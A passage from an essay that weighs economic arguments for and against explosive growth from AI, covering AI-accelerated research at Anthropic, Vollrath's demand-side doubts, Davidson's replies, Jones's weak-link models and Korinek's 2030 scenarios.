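The loop may close much sooner within AI software, where better algorithms directly increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Growth there accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. In the idea production function, r equals λ/(1−φ), which is only one-third in the example above. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. AI software could therefore improve explosively even if research as a whole faces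 steep diminishing returns.

The two kinds of loop can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research sectors that use one another's discoveries and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Several models surveyed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) give more weight to the steps that are hard to improve, which hold back the rest. The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, which growth models can't settle.

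### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

The best measurement of AI's contribution to research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmarks used. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

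In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take very roughly ten times the research labour. (She works at METR but did not take part in the study.) Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, that requires four to nine times the labour. Her estimate is higher because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve times.

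Returns diminish when a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace. Cotra adds that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. This is the pattern semi-endogenous growth theory predicts, here within a single company, and it fits Vollrath's argument well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

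Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the speed-up. He argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power would explain much of the gain. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives, and the evidence that could settle the question is confidential. Even on his account, AI has added to research effort.

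### Solving a Millennium problem in 88 hours

In mathematics, OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow and one of several major open problems that AI solved that year. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work, though an agent's hour may be worth much more or less than a mathematician's. Credit is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

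The proof casts serious doubt on Mi and colleagues' assumption that people must always supply the creative step. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the result. A theorem also adds nothing to measured productivity until somebody uses it to make something better or cheaper.

### Productivity in the wider economy

Economy-wide figures show much less. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, compares this with the 1980s, when Solow joked that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford is more optimistic. He told Fortune (2026) that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, though he wants to see several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. Daly (2026), in *The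 AI Moment?*, considers AI's effect on productivity growth still uncertain.

None of these figures is a test of Vollrath's argument. Brynjolfsson's is for a year that was nearly over before most of the speed-up METR measured took place, and it doesn't separate growth due to new ideas from growth due to office workers finishing their tasks sooner. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite the Navier–Stokes result and believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they still consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%. Slow growth in the next few years would not refute Vollrath's argument, because in the example with 1−φ = 3, productivity growth is still below 2% five years after research effort starts growing by 20% a year.

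## Why faster research might not bring explosive output

Vollrath thought AI researchers could make productivity grow about ten times as fast, but he didn't expect output to do the same. Open Philanthropy had asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI systems could replace people in all tasks. He answered "Like 0% low" for gross world product and "probably like 20%" for productivity.

He kept the second number low because he doubted that AI could improve everything people buy. It might invent a lighter material that makes aircraft cheaper, but he didn't see what it could do for a massage parlour or an exercise class. He put the first number near zero for two further reasons. People might respond to fast-rising productivity by working and investing less, and they might spend their gains on things that improve slowly. Only the fall in work and investment can explain the gap between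 the two numbers, because spending on things that improve slowly also holds back average productivity.

### The worker who retires at 35

Output is productivity multiplied by inputs, so it stalls if inputs shrink as fast as productivity grows. Vollrath imagines productivity growing by 30% a year, with a third of the gain reaching wages, so that pay rises by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. Someone who starts work at 21 has roughly four times the living standard by 35, before counting promotions or the high returns on any savings. That person could retire, work 15 hours a week, or take every other year off to travel. Vollrath thought this would be great, but if people worked less, gross world product might not rise at all.

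To cancel productivity growth of 30% a year, inputs would have to fall by 23% every year. Moving from a 40-hour week to a 15-hour week would cancel less than four years of growth, even if the stock of machines shrank in the same proportion. After ten years, people would have to be working under three hours a week. Past behaviour suggests a much smaller response. In Vollrath's figures for the United States from 1950 to 2000, shorter hours offset only about a sixth of productivity growth.

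Davidson objected that if AI took over most production too, people could work less without output falling. Output would then be Y = AK, where A is productivity and K is the stock of machines, including robots. Vollrath thought this was "probably eventually right", but he wrote that people might even then choose to have fewer machines as productivity rose, since one family can use only so many robot servants. Davidson took him to mean that people could have 30% growth without working but might still prefer less growth, and Vollrath agreed.

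### How fast growth in one product can "eat itself"

Vollrath's second argument extends his account of the shift to services. When goods are complements, people want them together, so if one becomes cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to the others. Shoes and live concerts are complements in this sense, while two kinds of shoes are close substitutes. When a fast-improving product's share of spending falls, its weight in aggregate productivity growth also falls.

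Suppose products A and B are perfect complements, meaning people always consume them in the same proportion, and people start by spending equal amounts on each. Productivity grows by 50% a year in A and by 10% in B, and prices follow costs.

| Years from the start | Share of spending on A | Growth in aggregate productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 4% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |

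By the tenth year, A costs less than a twentieth as much as B, so its rapid progress hardly matters any more. Neither industry has slowed down, and people are about five times as well off as they were at the start. But growth keeps falling towards 10%, the rate at which B improves. If B never improved, growth would fall to zero, as in Coey's (2025) example of computer code and houses.

How quickly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Perfect complements have a σ of 0. At σ = 0.5 the decline takes twice as long as at σ = 0, so growth is still 17% after ten years. At σ = 1 the spending shares never change and growth stays at 30%. Above 1, growth rises towards 50% because a growing share of people's spending goes to A.

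Vollrath's evidence that σ is below 1 is that spending has shifted towards services. When refrigerators became cheap, for example, people didn't buy ten or twelve of them. This is good evidence about broad categories of spending in the past, but it doesn't show how slow the slowest product would be once AI could do everything.

Vollrath wrote that if AI improved every product by at least 20% a year, the economy's growth rate would tend towards 20%. New kinds of product could also attract spending and keep growth high, at least for a while, but their effect on measured growth is uncertain. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* gives an example in which full automation speeds up production of an existing good and also makes a second good possible, and GDP growth could rise or fall as a result. A new product that people love but that improves slowly would draw spending away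 from products that are improving fast.

There is also some tension between this argument and the question Vollrath was answering. If AI can replace people in all tasks, a product can improve slowly only because customers want it that way. Vollrath gives one such case, saying he doesn't want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He also predicts that people will move into traditional, by-hand work whose selling point is its inefficiency, though he called this pure speculation. His near-zero estimate therefore depends on such goods making up a large share of spending early enough to keep growth below 30%, and nobody knows whether they would.

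### Davidson's replies

Davidson first pointed out that average income worldwide was about a sixth of the US average, so gross world product would rise sixfold if AI let everyone catch up. Vollrath called this a good counterargument, since the effects of demand might be small while billions of people were still acquiring the durable goods that rich countries take for granted. He added that growth of 30% would soon make everyone rich enough for those effects to appear, though perhaps that was still 100 years away. At 30% a year, a sixfold rise would take about seven years, which is soon but would still be a period of explosive growth.

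Davidson's next example was the very rich. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average, so everyone else's consumption seemed to have plenty of room to grow. Vollrath replied that Jeff Bezos had roughly 60,000 times as much wealth as he did, but not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Most of Bezos's income goes back into investments, which Vollrath said are not part of GDP. That is true of buying existing shares, but GDP does include new factories and warehouses. Bezos probably spends the rest of his income on things that take a lot of labour by design, such as a bespoke suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers spin by hand.

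When Davidson asked what would happen if everyone consumed what Bezos does, Vollrath gave an example. Ninety-nine people each consume one unit of goods, made from one unit of inputs. Bezos consumes 10,000 units that take two units of inputs each. The economy makes 10,099 units from 20,099 units of inputs, so productivity is slightly above one half. If all 100 people live like Bezos, the economy makes a million units from two million units of inputs, and productivity falls to exactly one half.

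The example shows that higher consumption needn't mean higher productivity. But it is a poor argument against explosive growth of output, because output in it rises 99-fold. Vollrath had begun by warning Davidson of the opposite case, in which productivity could soar without output. The obstacle to the 99-fold rise is that it would take about 100 times the inputs, and Vollrath doubted, probably rightly, that people would want to use so many resources on luxury suits.

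Davidson had an easier case to make about military rivalry. If AI made weapons much cheaper to produce, countries competing for influence might spend more on them. Vollrath agreed, and wrote that when people or governments buy more of what gets cheaper, the fast-improving product comes to dominate the economy, and overall growth approaches the rate of the fastest-improving product instead of the slowest.

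Davidson's last example was robots that could mine raw materials and build the factories to make more robots. He suggested that even if people had all the butlers they wanted, they might keep building robots to do medical research. Vollrath accepted this too. He wrote that people will probably always want to be a little healthier, and may want it more as life gets better, because they have more to live for. He could see people continuing to build these robots, or letting the robots reproduce indefinitely. Since national accounts count new machines and research as investment, output could then grow explosively even if nobody wanted more goods like refrigerators.

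By the end of the exchange, Vollrath had softened his position from "0%". He wrote that higher productivity would be a drag on further growth, and he was sure that productivity would eventually reach a maximum. But he was open to a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 times today's level, which might be decades or centuries away. At 30% a year, productivity would rise 100-fold in under 18 years and 1,000-fold in about 26. A ceiling that high would allow a long period of explosive growth, unless the drag became strong well before productivity reached it. Vollrath called the strength of the drag an open question, which is hard to reconcile with giving explosive output almost no chance.

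On 11 July 2023, Vollrath published a blog post called "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?", with a subtitle that ends "The answer is No." The post was still the newest on the blog in 2025.

### Weak links

Other economists reach a related conclusion by looking at production rather than demand. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady rate, because the few remaining tasks limit growth. Charles Jones now calls these tasks weak links. His favourite example in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

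Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so Jones estimates that even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist reports his calculation that GDP would rise by just 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

That second figure depends heavily on σ, applied here to tasks instead of products. If a fraction s of inputs becomes unlimited and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

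(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With s = 0.5, the formula implies that output rises by a factor of 1.19 if σ is 0.2, which matches Jones's 19%, and doubles if σ is 0.5. The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output could rise up to 2.4-fold even with σ at 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to a summary of a talk they gave (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

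Their forecasts vary widely. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an early 2026 version had output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, in which every task improves like computer chips under Moore's Law, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by then, based on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

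Coey mainly objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, the more a bottleneck costs, the more people will pay to remove it, so research should concentrate on the weak links. This objection is serious for Jones and Tonetti's slower forecasts but less serious for Vollrath's argument, because inventors can't profit from speeding up a meal that diners want to be slow.

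The two kinds of bottleneck also lead to different long-run predictions. Jones's weak links disappear once machines can do the remaining tasks, and he thinks annual growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. Vollrath's bottleneck lasts as long as people prefer things that machines cannot improve, so it would remain even in the world Open Philanthropy asked about, where AI can do everything.

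### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones has also made shorter-term projections with Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic employs both Korinek and Jones, and its research institute published the paper.

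| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks affected by AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | – | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

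Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, although they note that published estimates range from below to above 1. Even in their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches only about half of Davidson's threshold. They also asked nearly 11,000 US adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers came closest to the substantial scenario.

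Output grows faster than productivity in all three scenarios, the opposite of what Vollrath predicted. AI makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. But Korinek and colleagues assume a fixed response of capital to its rate of return and don't model people's decisions about saving. Their results therefore don't show whether very rich people would stop accumulating machines, and few people would be that rich by 2030.

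Very little of this growth comes from new ideas. AI raises output mainly by doing existing work, and its contribution to research increases the stock of ideas by well under 1% in every scenario. The extra research effort has little time to build up by 2030, and physical tasks still limit it in the model. Korinek and colleagues think these effects are probably a lower bound, because the estimates leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

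*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, makes a more basic criticism that is close to Vollrath's view. It argues that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for. This criticism only partly applies to Korinek and colleagues. The complementary tasks in their model produce the shift in spending that Vollrath describes, but all the tasks combine into a single final good, and people in the model always want more of it.

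### Explosive growth before the bottlenecks go

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make the case against Vollrath's near-zero estimate. They argue that AI workers could multiply very quickly, and that a growing AI workforce would bring back the increasing returns behind Davidson's feedback loop. They also argue that automating many tasks in a short period would cause a large jump in output. This last argument is the most relevant here because it holds even if people remain a bottleneck. Pethokoukis quotes them calling it a "worst case argument".

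In Jones's example, automating half of all inputs eventually makes output 2.4 times as high, and the growth rate depends on how quickly this happens. Spread over 30 years, that increase adds less than 3% a year. Over three years, it adds about 33% a year, enough to pass Davidson's threshold without any further progress. Such a burst would end once the automation was complete, but Davidson's definition doesn't require explosive growth to last.

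Three years would be extraordinarily fast for half of the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, which is already much faster than past technologies spread. But that scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and robots would have to do much of the remaining work. Besiroglu's research group later built a model of AI automation that accounts for how slow sectors tend to hold back growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the group reports that the model made large accelerations look easier to achieve than the group had expected.

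Economists who have considered the same arguments disagree widely about the odds of explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu put them at about 65%. Clancy, who shares many of Vollrath's doubts and has written sympathetically about his explanation of the slowdown, still put them at 10% to 20%.
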